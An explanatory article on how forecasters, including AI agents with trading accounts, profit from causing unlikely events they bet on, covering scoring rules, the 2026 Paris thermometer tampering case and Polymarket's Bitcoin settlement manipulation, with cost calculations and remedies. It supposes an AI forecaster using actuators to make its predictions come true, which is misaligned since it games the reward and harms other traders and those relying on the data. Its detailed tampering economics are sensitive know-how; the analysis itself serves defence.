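# AI forecasters that can cause the unlikely events they bet on

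## How forecasters are paid, and when causing an unlikely event is profitable

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. When a contract sells for 5 cents, traders collectively estimate the chance of the event at about 5%. Usually, none of them can do much to affect the event. But on 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call about the company's quarterly results by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Users of two betting platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, had bet on which words would come up in the call. Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the size of that market at $84,000.

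Armstrong read the list in a few seconds. A trader who could have arranged this in advance would have bought the contracts on the least expected words and then had Armstrong say them. Any forecaster who profits from a correct prediction faces a similar choice if they have an actuator, meaning a way to change the outcome other than the forecast itself, such as money, messages, code or hired people. A tail intervention is the use of an actuator to cause an event that others thought very unlikely, so that a prediction of it comes true. The forecaster may be a person or an AI agent with a trading account. In both cases, whether the intervention is profitable depends mostly on the formula for the pay.

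### Scores that reward honesty

A forecast of 90% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. The principal (whoever requests and pays for the forecast) therefore needs a scoring rule, a formula that sets the pay from the reported probability and the outcome. The obvious formula, $1,000 times the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects $580 if she reports 70% and $700 if she reports 100%, so she reports 100%.

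The logarithmic score fixes this by using the logarithm of that probability. If she believes r and reports p, her expected score is r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p = r. Exaggerating is now too risky, because someone who gives 0% to the outcome that happens scores minus infinity, according to the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform. The best possible score is zero, for giving 100% to the outcome that happens, so a principal who pays in real money would add a fixed fee, which doesn't change the incentives.

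The other common choice is the quadratic score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) define it in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* as twice the probability reported for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is equivalent to the Brier score, which many forecasting tournaments use. They also point out that the log score, with its sign reversed, is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

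Both scores are proper, meaning that no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call this property essential for evaluating forecasts. But the proof varies the report while holding the probability of the event fixed, so it assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) note that work on prediction markets generally makes the same assumption, and that some of the best-known markets violate it. A congressional staffer, for example, knows more than the public about how a vote will go and can also influence it, and sometimes a trader's edge comes from that influence.

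An actuator does not make lying profitable. Once the forecaster has done whatever she is going to do to the event, her best report is still her honest belief. What she gains is a second thing to choose, the probability itself. (A forecast can also change the outcome through the people who read it, with no actuator at all, which is a different problem.)

### Pay against the market price

Absolute pay depends only on the forecaster's own score. Relative pay is her score minus the score of a reference forecast, such as the market price. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market based on relative pay. An automated market maker displays the current forecast. Anyone may replace it, and whoever does so collects the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one.

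With the log score, a trader who moves the price from m to r receives b ln(r/m) if the event happens and b ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)) if it does not. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives the same formula for any number of outcomes. The constant b is the money per unit of score. It also measures liquidity, since a trader must spend more to move the price when b is larger.

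If b = $1,000, moving a market from m = 1% to r = 90% amounts to buying about 6,792 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. The contracts cost the trader about $2,293 in total, because the price rises from 1 cent to 90 cents as she buys. She makes a profit of about $4,500 if the event happens and loses the $2,293 if it doesn't.

Metaculus uses both absolute and relative rewards, though it gives them in points. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat prior, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. That prior gets the same score whichever way the question turns out, so the comparison only subtracts a constant, and the Baseline score is in effect absolute. Its Peer score is relative because it compares a forecaster with everybody else on the question.

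### The break-even cost

Suppose now that the trader can raise the probability from 1% to 90% herself, at a cost c. Should she?

Absolute log pay rewards a forecaster for making an outcome more certain in either direction, so raising an event's probability from 1% to 90% lowers her expected pay. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a short essay on Hanson's rule, derives that an honest forecaster with belief p expects −b times the entropy of p. Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is zero for a sure thing and greatest at 50%. She expects −$56 at 1% and −$325 at 90%, because the outcome is much less certain at 90%. The intervention therefore lowers her expected pay by about $269, before she has spent anything on it. She would gain $56 by making the event completely certain, or by making sure it does not happen, which would usually be much easier.

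Relative pay is another matter. Her expected profit before costs is

b × [ r ln(r/m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)) ]

and the expression in brackets is the relative entropy of r from m, a standard measure of how far one probability lies from another. With the numbers above it comes to 0.9 × $4,500 − 0.1 × $2,293, or about $3,820. This is the break-even cost, the most she could spend on causing the event and still not lose by it. If she can make the event certain the figure rises to b ln(1/m), about $4,605.

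The table shows the expected change in pay for interventions of different strengths, before subtracting the cost of the intervention. Every case starts from a probability of 1% and uses b = $1,000.

| Probability after the intervention | Absolute pay, log score | Relative pay, log score | Relative pay, quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$42 | $4 | $0.20 |
| 10% | −$269 | $144 | $16 |
| 50% | −$637 | $1,614 | $480 |
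| 90% | −$269 | $3,820 | $1,584 |
| 100% | +$56 | $4,605 | $1,960 |

The formula assumes that the trader would have agreed with the market if she had not interfered with the event. If she thought the chance was 5%, she could have earned about $41 just by reporting that estimate, and her break-even cost drops by that much.

The quadratic column uses that score's expected gain, which is b times the squared distance between the two forecasts, here 2(r − m)². Its figures are smaller, but a principal could offset that by choosing a larger b. The more important difference is how much more each rule pays for making a rarer event certain. Under the log rule, making a 50% event certain earns $693, and making a one-in-a-million event certain earns about $13,800, twenty times as much. Under the quadratic rule the two figures are $500 and just under $2,000, and no event can earn more than $2,000. The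 market maker's maximum loss differs in a similar way. For N outcomes that start out equally likely, *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives this maximum as b log N under the log rule and (N − 1)b/N under the quadratic. As N increases, the log figure grows without limit, while the quadratic one stays below b.

Being able to cause an unlikely event is, on average, more profitable than knowing in advance whether it will happen. The essay on Hanson's rule describes b as the price of information, since a trader who learns something relevant expects to earn b times the uncertainty it removes. A trader who learns in advance whether a 1% event will happen gains $56 on average, because 99 times in 100 she learns that it won't. A trader who can make it happen gains $4,605, about 82 times as much.

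Real tournaments also reward a forecaster much more for causing an unlikely event than for correctly ruling it out. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, consider a question on which the crowd's forecast is 5%, scored by a Brier score relative to the crowd. A forecaster who knows the event won't happen and says 0% beats the crowd by only 0.00125, whereas they observe that good forecasters tend to average margins of 0.05 or better. If we apply the same formula to a forecaster who says 100% and makes the event happen, the margin is 0.45.

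They also found a mild version of the absolute incentive. A forecaster who wants a good (low) average Brier score should avoid hard questions. If her average is what a perfect forecaster would get on events with a 10% probability, she should skip every event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even when she knows the exact probability. This version is mild because it leads her to seek out events that are already predictable rather than make events more predictable.

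### Why her record looks excellent

The trader in the example honestly reports a probability of 90%, and she is right to believe it.

Gneiting and Raftery define calibration as the statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them happen. Suppose our trader repeats her trick on a hundred questions to which the market gives 1%. She says 90% each time and about ninety of the events happen, so she is calibrated. Her average log score is about −0.33, against −4.15 for the market. Meteorologists often rate forecasters by a skill score, which gives the reference forecast 0 and a perfect forecast 1. With the market as the reference, she would get 0.92.

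When a forecaster causes the unlikely events she bets on, the other traders may look incompetent, because events they gave a 1% chance keep happening. An insider with excellent sources would have the same record as her. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know what would have happened if she had not intervened, and the score doesn't include that.

### Whose forecast stands at 1%

All of this assumes that someone else made the 1% forecast. If the forecaster made it herself and can no longer change it, then under absolute pay she is about $4,595 worse off if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under relative pay, the difference is the same $4,595 if she is measured against a forecast of 50%, and about $1,650 if she is measured against one of 5%. In each of these cases she has a reason to prevent the event. A forecaster who plans to cause the event therefore has to submit her new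 forecast before it happens and before the others raise theirs. If the price has already reached 50% by the time she trades, a forecast of 100% earns her only $693.

If the market opened at 50% and another trader sensibly moved it to 1%, our trader makes $4,605 by moving it to 100% and causing the event. Of that, $3,912 comes from the sensible trader and $693 from the operator of the market. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the cap on the operator's loss, b ln n for n outcomes, as a central achievement of this line of research. The cap protects the operator, but it doesn't limit what an intervener can take from the other traders.

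If one person makes both trades, the payments on the 1% forecast cancel. She gets $693 if she causes the event, against an expected $637 if she stops at 1% and doesn't intervene. The gain is $56, the same as under absolute pay, so relative pay adds to the reward for causing the event only when someone else made the 1% forecast.

It also rewards keeping them wrong, since a lower m raises the profit. Economists distinguish this price manipulation from outcome manipulation, although one trader could easily do both. Sempere and Lawsen describe a dubious organization called Delphi Analytica, which in 2017 released a poll that had the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. Contracts on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. A political scientist who investigated suspected that moving the betting markets was one motive, though probably not the main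 one.

### When several traders can push

Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007) was, to their knowledge, the first formal analysis of outcome manipulation. In their model, the traders are employees who bet on whether a company project will finish on time, and each can make an effort to change the chance that it does. Those who bet on success help the project along while those who bet against it slow it down, so much of their effort cancels out and is wasted.

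The traders' opposing efforts don't cancel completely, though. In the model's case of two equally cautious traders, the net push is towards the less likely outcome, upward when the price is below 50% and downward when it is above, but never by enough to carry the price past 50%. This happens because a given effort multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which moves a probability near 50% further than one near 0 or 1. In a market at 10%, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so the same effort moves it further.

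That model makes it expensive to cause unlikely events. Raising an event's probability from 1% to 90% multiplies its odds by 891, while raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies them by 9. This seems fair for events that are unlikely because they are hard to bring about, but quite wrong for events that are unlikely only because nobody has had a reason to cause them, such as an executive reciting buzzwords at the end of a call.

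Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, study Hanson's kind of market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each control half of the outcome. The price starts at 50%. Alice trades, then Bob may trade, then both vote, and the contract pays the average of the votes. If Alice has moved the price up, she does best to vote up, whatever Bob does. If she has left it below 80% (under the log rule), Bob does best to take it to 100% and vote with her. Above 80% he earns more by voting against her, so that the contract pays only 50 cents. At exactly 80% he makes $223 either way, if b is $1,000. A very confident price therefore gives anyone who can still change the outcome a reason to do so. When Alice thinks that Bob will probably trade, she stops at 80%, or at 20% on the other side, to leave him a share of the profit. The price then contains very little of the information that either of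 them had.

### Liquidity and resale

*Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, by the pseudonymous blogger Lsusr, illustrates the general argument with a market whose contracts pay a dollar if Lsusr publishes a blog post tomorrow. If Lsusr doesn't care either way, Lsusr can profit at any price below a dollar by buying contracts and publishing, or at any price above zero by betting against the post and not writing it. Lsusr need not know about the market, because another trader can buy the contracts and offer Lsusr a small fee for the post.

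Suppose Lsusr would want $500 to change plans. On this account, the market works as a forecast only while its liquidity, roughly the size of bet it can absorb without the price moving much, is below $500. This is awkward because liquidity is otherwise what makes a prediction market good.

The break-even formula gives a threshold that depends on the price as well as the liquidity, b. In a log market at 1%, spending $500 to make the post certain is worthwhile once b passes about $109, compared with about $721 at 50%. Above $721, no price is safe, because either posting or not posting earns at least $500.

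Some of Lsusr's readers saw no failure here. One said the market predicts the outcome very well, since at the start nobody knew whether there would be a post, and then everybody did. Another replied that if all outcomes are equally easy to bring about, the best odds are on the least likely one, so trading makes the world less predictable. Someone else asked how to encourage Lsusr to write more. The answer was to buy shares in the outcome one doesn't want, since anyone who can cause an event can profit by taking the other side of a bet against it.

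A trader who can cause an unlikely event may have little reason to go through with it, as one commenter argued with an example. A contract pays $100 if a post appears, and it trades at $1. The person who controls the post buys one. Other traders work out what she is planning and bid the price up to $99. She can now write the post and make $99, or sell the contract and make $98 with no work or risk. She sells, and then no longer has a reason to write the post. A reader who had maintained that a liquid market would end up correct, with a post very likely, conceded the point. The commenter concluded that such markets reward people for making unlikely events somewhat likely, but only weakly reward them for making those events happen.

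The argument is good, but it depends on how many contracts other traders will buy at the raised price. Our trader holds 6,792 contracts. If the price rises from 90 to 99 cents and others will buy all of them at 99, she clears about $4,430 by selling, which is more than she could expect from acting even if acting were free. If the only buyer is the automated market maker, her own selling drives the price down to 10 cents and she clears about $2,207. She would then still prefer to act if acting costs less than about $1,613. If nobody buys after her and pushes the price up, or she trades too close to the deadline for anyone to notice, she can't sell at a raised price. Anyone who does pay 99 cents is trusting her to cause the event, whereas the argument assumes she will sell instead.

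### What an intervention costs

In practice, c includes the risk of prison. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that stock traders almost never bet against a company and then sabotage it, for example by burning down its factory. In 2002 a systems administrator bet on a fall in the shares of the brokerage PaineWebber and planted destructive code in its computers. He lost money and was caught. In 2010 someone who had bet against a mid-sized European company poisoned its chief executive, who survived, and the poisoner was also caught. The successful cases mostly involve ransomware or stolen data.

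Prediction markets usually have far less money at stake than stock markets, so according to the post there should be even less sabotage in them, except when the events are far easier to influence than a company's value. That exception is large, and covers bets that someone can settle by saying a word at the end of an earnings call, as well as a bet on the weather in Paris that depends on a single airport thermometer. The post also recommends ensuring that investigators can subpoena trading records.

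## The Paris airport thermometer, April 2026

On 15 April 2026, the temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall. Then, in 12 minutes, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C. The thermometer belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service, and air traffic controllers rely on the station's data. Polymarket also used the data to settle bets on the day's highest temperature, and one trader made more than $21,000, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

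Something similar had happened nine days earlier, on 6 April. Around 7 p.m., after an afternoon at about 18°C, the reading jumped to 22°C and then dropped back, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Euronews (2026) reported a 4°C rise, also in twelve minutes.

### The contracts

Polymarket offers a separate contract for each whole degree. Struct (2026), a website that tracks Polymarket's trades, shows the rules for 14 April. The winning contract was the one for the highest temperature recorded at the Charles de Gaulle station at any time that day, as shown on the website Weather Underground. Once the day's data were final, no later correction could change the result.

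The trader who won on 15 April staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That is 21,517 contracts at about 0.55 cents each, a price equivalent to a chance of winning of about 0.55%.

Reports disagree about which contracts these were. Insurance Journal describes a bet that 18°C would not be the day's high, while Kennedy and colleagues describe a bet on 22°C. A high of 19°C would have won the bet against 18°C but not the one on 22°C. Reports also disagree about the winnings. Kennedy and colleagues give $14,000 for the first evening and $20,000 for the second. With NPR's more exact figure for the second evening, the total is about $35,000. Euronews reports a profit of almost €30,000 on 6 April alone, which is inconsistent with those figures.

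For the trader to win $21,398, people on the other side of the bet had to risk that much for a chance to share $119. Such lopsided bets are routine in these markets. In the last trades on a contract for 14 April, when it had almost certainly lost, one person paid $308 to bet against it and stood to gain 31 cents.

### What is known and what is guesswork

Somebody very probably tampered with the thermometer. Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a complaint with the airport police after "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. According to NPR, the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance at the airport, told Insurance Journal that humidity also plunged. That fits a heat source next to the instrument, since warming air by 5°C without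 adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter.

The hair dryer theory began as speculation on the forum of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, and Euronews called it an unverified rumour. Other people suggested a lighter. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) adds that the sensor was on a public road and easy to reach, which makes the theory plausible but doesn't confirm it.

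The evidence against the trader is circumstantial. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and the account disappeared after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. But someone who had noticed the first spike could have bet $119 hoping for another. It is also unclear whether one person won on both evenings, since DL News counted a handful of new accounts among the winners.

Police and prosecutors were still investigating the case at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). The article mentions no arrest, charge or confirmed method.

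### What such a plan is worth

Suppose a trader in this position plans the spike herself and gives it an even chance of working. Polymarket matches traders with one another, so she knows her stake and payout in advance. She breaks even on average if causing the spike costs half the $21,517 payout, minus her $119 stake, or about $10,600.

A lighter costs a dollar or two, and $300 should cover a decent cordless hair dryer and the trip to the airport. On those figures, the plan is worth trying if it has even a 2% chance of success.

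Legal risk changes this considerably. Météo-France's complaint alleges tampering with an automated data processing system. In a case about a cyberattack on the interior ministry, the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) stated that the penalty for a related aggravated offence was ten years in prison. That case involved a suspected organised gang and a State system of personal data, so a person who warmed a thermometer alone would presumably face less. If our trader would pay $200,000 to avoid a conviction, the plan is worthwhile only if her chance of conviction is below about 5%. If she would pay $1 million, the limit is about 1%. Nobody knows the real chance, but the investigation is still open after four months, which suggests that conviction is far from certain.

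The trader's calculation also leaves out the danger to everyone else. Hallali pointed out that airports use the same data to choose runways and space out aircraft, and that crews use it to calibrate altitude and fuel. A false reading could therefore do far more damage than the bet is worth, and she would be held responsible only if someone caught her.

### Changing the reading instead of the weather

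The resolution source of a bet is the measurement or publication that decides which side has won. Brian Armstrong caused the event itself when he read out his list of words on the Coinbase call. In Paris the evening stayed cool, and only the resolution source, the thermometer reading, changed. The trader gets the same payout either way, but no bettor could afford to warm the air over a whole airport by 5°C, whereas a household appliance might be enough to warm the air around one instrument.

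Settling the bets on the day's highest temperature made tampering easier still. A maximum depends on a single moment, so a few minutes of heat at any hour could settle the bet. If the contracts had used the day's average, 12 minutes at 5°C too warm would have moved the result by about 0.04°C. Lowering the maximum would have been harder, because someone would have had to keep the thermometer cool all afternoon.

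The cost also didn't depend on how unlikely the event was. A reading of 22°C is not unusual in April. The average daily high for the month at this station is 15.8°C and the record is 28.6°C, according to Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* (2026). A reading of 22°C became unlikely on 15 April because the afternoon was over and the air was cooling.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which unlikely events take more effort to cause, therefore doesn't fit tampering with a thermometer. The tool and the trip cost the same whatever the market price. At 25 cents a contract, a $119 stake buys 476 contracts, and an even chance of success gives an expected profit of $119. At 0.55 cents, the expected profit is $10,600. A tamperer therefore has reason to wait until the other traders are nearly certain the event won't happen.

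Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, found that after an hour of trading, forecasts from Kalshi's markets for seven American cities had errors about 10% smaller than those of the best single public forecast. The Paris price may likewise have been a good estimate of the weather. But it seems not to have reflected the chance that someone would interfere with the thermometer, even though Infoclimat's members had flagged the first spike.

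Tampering with a resolution source is at least easier to detect than causing the event. In Paris, neighbouring weather stations provided a good estimate of what the thermometer would otherwise have shown, but there is no similar way to estimate how the Coinbase call would otherwise have gone.

The same problem arises wherever a bet depends on one source that people can influence, because a bettor can then win by changing the report without changing the event. An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. *Hacking Polymarket* (Schneier, 2026) describes threats against a journalist whose story was being used to verify an event.

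### How Polymarket responded

From 19 April, Polymarket still settled its Paris bets on readings from a single station, but at a different airport, Le Bourget, according to the rules in Struct's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 19?* (2026). The rules in Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?* (2026) also name Le Bourget, and add only that Weather Underground's table of daily observations takes priority over its summary of the day's high.

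The winners apparently kept their money. dev.ua reported that Polymarket did not cancel the suspicious contracts or refund the losing bettors, and Engadget found no sign that anyone had to return winnings. In July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website, but ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) gives the reason as unauthorised gambling, a concern that dates from 2024.

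Moving to Le Bourget helps only if that thermometer is harder to reach, because the break-even cost and the number of instruments a tamperer has to warm stay the same.

### Using several thermometers

The obvious remedy is to use more stations and settle the bet on the median, or middle, reading. A tamperer then has to raise the readings at two stations out of three, or three out of five. An average would protect much less. If she warms one of three thermometers by 15°C, which a hair dryer can do, the average rises by 5°C.

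The extra equipment costs only $300 a station, which would hardly deter her. The bigger problem for her is that each visit can fail or get her caught. The table shows her expected gain from the 15 April bet after all costs, assuming that she tampers with as few stations as she can and that each visit carries a 3% risk of a conviction she would pay $200,000 to avoid. The 3% and $200,000 figures are only illustrative.

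| Stations in the median | Stations she must raise | Gain if each attempt has a 50% chance | Gain if each attempt has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $4,300 | $12,900 |
| 3 | 2 | −$7,200 | $4,900 |
| 5 | 3 | −$15,800 | −$2,800 |

In this example, three stations would deter a clumsy tamperer, but it would take five to deter a skilled one. Bigger bets would require even more stations, and the markets are growing. Kalshi told Bloomberg that trading in its weather and climate contracts was up 500% from the year before and on track for $1.1 billion a year.

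The order of the calculation also matters. If the market takes the median of the stations' highest readings of the day, the trader can drive from one station to the next and warm each thermometer in turn, because each false maximum stays on record. If the market instead takes the median at each moment and then the highest of those medians, she has to warm two thermometers at the same time. She would then need an accomplice, who could expose her. Averaging over time, which *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) suggests for bets on asset prices, would force her to stay longer at each thermometer.

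Under a deal with Kalshi announced in August 2026, The Weather Company compares readings with nearby stations and weather models before Kalshi settles its contracts, and rejects physically implausible values. This check should catch a 5°C jump that no neighbouring station shows. A one-degree change is much harder to tell from ordinary local variation, and it can still decide a contract. If the Paris trader did bet against 18°C, a reading of 19°C would have earned the same $21,398 and attracted less attention.

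More thermometers also don't help if someone alters the figures afterwards. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska writes that gamblers in St. Louis and other American cities in the 1920s offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperatures that newspapers printed. Others in St. Louis tampered with the figures while messenger boys carried them to newspaper offices. The Weather Bureau responded by asking newspapers to refuse any report with erasures.

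## Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts

A bet can also resolve on a market price, which anyone with enough money can change by trading. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes. A new round opens every five minutes, day and night. An Up contract pays $1 if Bitcoin closes the round at or above its opening price, and a Down contract pays $1 if it closes lower.

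In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai and Ruizhe Jia of Stanford University and Shihao Yu of Singapore Management University examined the first eight weeks of this bet, about 16,000 rounds. They concluded that some traders were winning by moving the price of Bitcoin. They released the study in July 2026, and the November version also covers what happened after Polymarket changed its rules.

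### The two trades

Polymarket takes its opening and closing prices from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Until August 2026, each price was a single snapshot. Jia described the manipulation as two trades, according to a news item on the brokerage site Webull. A trader first buys Up contracts on Polymarket, then in the closing seconds buys enough Bitcoin on the exchange Binance to push the price above the round's opening price. A trader who holds Down contracts would sell Bitcoin instead.

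She can move Chainlink's figure, which draws on many exchanges, with a large order on Binance, the biggest one. The order also moves prices on the other exchanges, because traders profit from any gap between exchanges and so keep prices within a few hundredths of a percent of one another. She rarely needs to move the price far, because in the median round it changes by only 0.066%.

The bet is small compared with the Bitcoin market that decides its outcome. In the median round, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But the trader only has to outweigh the last few seconds of Bitcoin trading, and she can choose a time when few people are trading.

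### What the trading records show

Dai, Jia and Yu compared three periods: 100 days before Polymarket offered any bets of this kind, 126 days when it offered only fifteen-minute and four-hour versions, and 56 days when it also offered the five-minute version. Their main measure was order flow, the gap between how much Bitcoin traders aggressively bought and sold. After the five-minute launch, order flow in the last ten seconds of a round, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than in the first period.

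The last-second increase was much larger when the bet was still undecided. In about 6% of rounds, an Up contract cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds to go. The increase in those rounds was about 3.9 times the increase in the others.

Prices also tended to move back afterwards. A price rise caused by good news should last, whereas one caused by a trader pushing the price fades once that trader stops buying. In undecided rounds, about a quarter of the price change in the last ten seconds reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with about a tenth in other rounds. There was no such reversal before Polymarket offered these bets. The figure of a quarter is an average over all undecided rounds, including the many in which nobody pushed the price, so the reversal was probably larger in the rounds where someone did.

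To find likely pushes, the researchers divided each round's order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical ten-second order flow earlier in the round. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 rounds, as manipulated. Order flow in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million in these rounds and $68,000 in the rest. The manipulated rounds were disproportionately common at weekends and during the Asian and overnight hours, when trading is thin and the same amount of money moves the price further.

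### $8.2 million or $1.28 million

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profits of all 243,155 wallets that traded the contract. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. The 821 wallets that qualified made $8.2 million in the manipulated rounds and about $0.1 million in the other 14,460 rounds. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated rounds. Market makers, who quote prices to both buyers and sellers, lost the remaining $0.6 million.

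The crypto news site Unchained reported the $8.2 million figure. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) gives a second figure of $1.28 million, describing it as ordinary traders' net loss and the $8.2 million as the manipulators' gross gain. But the study itself puts ordinary traders' net loss at $7.6 million. Even SMU, Yu's university, repeats the $1.28 million on its website. It is unclear where that number came from, and only the $8.2 million fits the study's accounts.

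Neither figure is a true profit, because the $8.2 million leaves out trading fees and the cost of the pushes on Binance. The manipulators together made $5,096 in the average manipulated round, and the average push involved $1.7 million of Bitcoin. The buyer could resell the Bitcoin, so the cost of a push is the fees plus any loss on the resale. The average push was worthwhile if that cost was less than about 0.3% of the $1.7 million. If Binance charged 0.1% on each trade, the fees for buying and reselling would be about $3,400.

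### The switch to an average price

On 7 August 2026 Polymarket began settling these bets on average prices instead of single snapshots. The average covered 30 seconds at first and 60 seconds from 14 August. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as far as it would with a snapshot. Dai, Jia and Yu compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule.

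| | Single price, 20 May to 6 August | 60-second average, 14 August to 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in last-ten-second order flow since before the bets existed | 30% | 13% |
| Size of the jump in undecided rounds, compared with other rounds | 3.3 times | No detectable difference |
| How often a push against a favourite priced at 90% or more succeeded | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| How often such a favourite lost without a push | 0.7% | 2.0% |
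| Profit per manipulated round of the wallets classed as manipulators before the switch | $3,168 | $6 |

Traders could have adapted by pushing the price for the whole minute, although the cost of manipulating an average rises roughly in proportion to its length. They don't seem to have done so. A little more order flow moved into the earlier part of the final minute, but the shift was no larger in undecided rounds than in others. About $5,700 moved between wallets in the rounds with the most one-sided trading over the full minute, compared with about $5,600 in the rest.

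### Hedging, luck and news

The bursts of trading were too large to be innocent hedging by market makers. A market maker who has sold many Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and might buy Bitcoin as protection. But in the rounds with an upward push, market makers together had sold only about 1,350 more Up contracts than they had bought by the last ten seconds. They could lose at most about $1,350 on those contracts, far too little to explain buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin as protection.

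Luck is harder to dismiss as an explanation for part of the profits. The researchers picked the 821 wallets because they had made money in the manipulated rounds, so their combined profit was bound to be positive. The "ordinary traders" are mostly those left after removing these winners, so their losses also result partly from that selection. Lucky traders would also roughly break even in other rounds and stop winning after the switch, as they would after any other date.

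The period after the switch gives a rough idea of how much luck and ordinary skill contributed. The researchers applied the same profit rule to the rounds in that period with the most one-sided trading over the final minute. They found 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profits, even though there was little sign of manipulation by then. This is about $500 a round, a tenth of the earlier $5,096. Volume per round also fell by more than a third after the switch, so luck and ordinary skill might account for somewhat more than a tenth of the $8.2 million, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

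The best evidence of manipulation is the pattern of trading on Binance, which doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the wallets. News can also cause large one-sided trades that decide a bet, whatever the traders' motive, but news doesn't arrive more often when a Polymarket bet is close, and it didn't stop arriving in August.

### Who loses

The study also contains a mathematical model of the bet. Someone buys an Up contract for 50 cents. The buyer may be a manipulator or an ordinary bettor, and nobody can tell which. Next, an order to buy or sell Bitcoin arrives. It may come from an informed trader who knows whether Bitcoin is worth more or less than its price, or from someone trading for unrelated reasons. A purchase raises the price and a sale lowers it. One last order arrives before the bet settles. If the buyer of the Up contract was a manipulator, she controls this order. She does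 nothing if the price has risen, because her contract will pay. If the price has fallen, she buys Bitcoin to bring it back up.

The Bitcoin market maker knows that a late purchase may be an attempt to push the price, so he raises his price less after one. This makes the closing price less informative, because an informed trader's purchase now moves it less. The manipulator also places the last order, which might otherwise have come from an informed trader.

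The Bitcoin market looks healthier as a result. Late orders carry less information, so market makers fear them less and offer to trade more. In the last ten seconds of undecided rounds, the amount on offer near the current price rose by about 19% on Binance, relative to other rounds. It fell by about 64% on Polymarket, where market makers risked selling contracts to the person about to make those contracts pay out.

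An ordinary bettor can lose even if nobody pushes the price in her round. Suppose she holds an Up contract, and an early sale of Bitcoin is followed by a genuine late purchase. If the market had no manipulators, the price would return exactly to where it started and her contract would have an even chance of paying. When manipulators are in the market, the Bitcoin market maker gives the late purchase less weight, so the price ends slightly lower and her chance is worse. In the study's numerical example, she pays 50 cents for a contract that has a 47% chance of paying $1. Her losses go partly to the manipulator's profit, partly to the cost of the manipulator's pushes, and partly to the market maker on Polymarket, who charges 50 cents for a contract worth less.

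### Longer rounds

In the model, a single push can change the result only if earlier purchases and sales of Bitcoin have nearly cancelled out. More trading before the close makes this less likely. If informed traders place 30% of the orders, the chance that purchases and sales balance exactly is about 15% after 10 orders and 3.5% after 30. The manipulator's expected profit falls in proportion to that chance and approaches zero as the round gets longer.

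That calculation assumes that Bitcoin has a fixed true value, which informed trading gradually reveals, but the value keeps changing. If every order were random, the chance of a balance would fall only from 25% to 14%. Real five- and fifteen-minute rounds are probably closer to this case.

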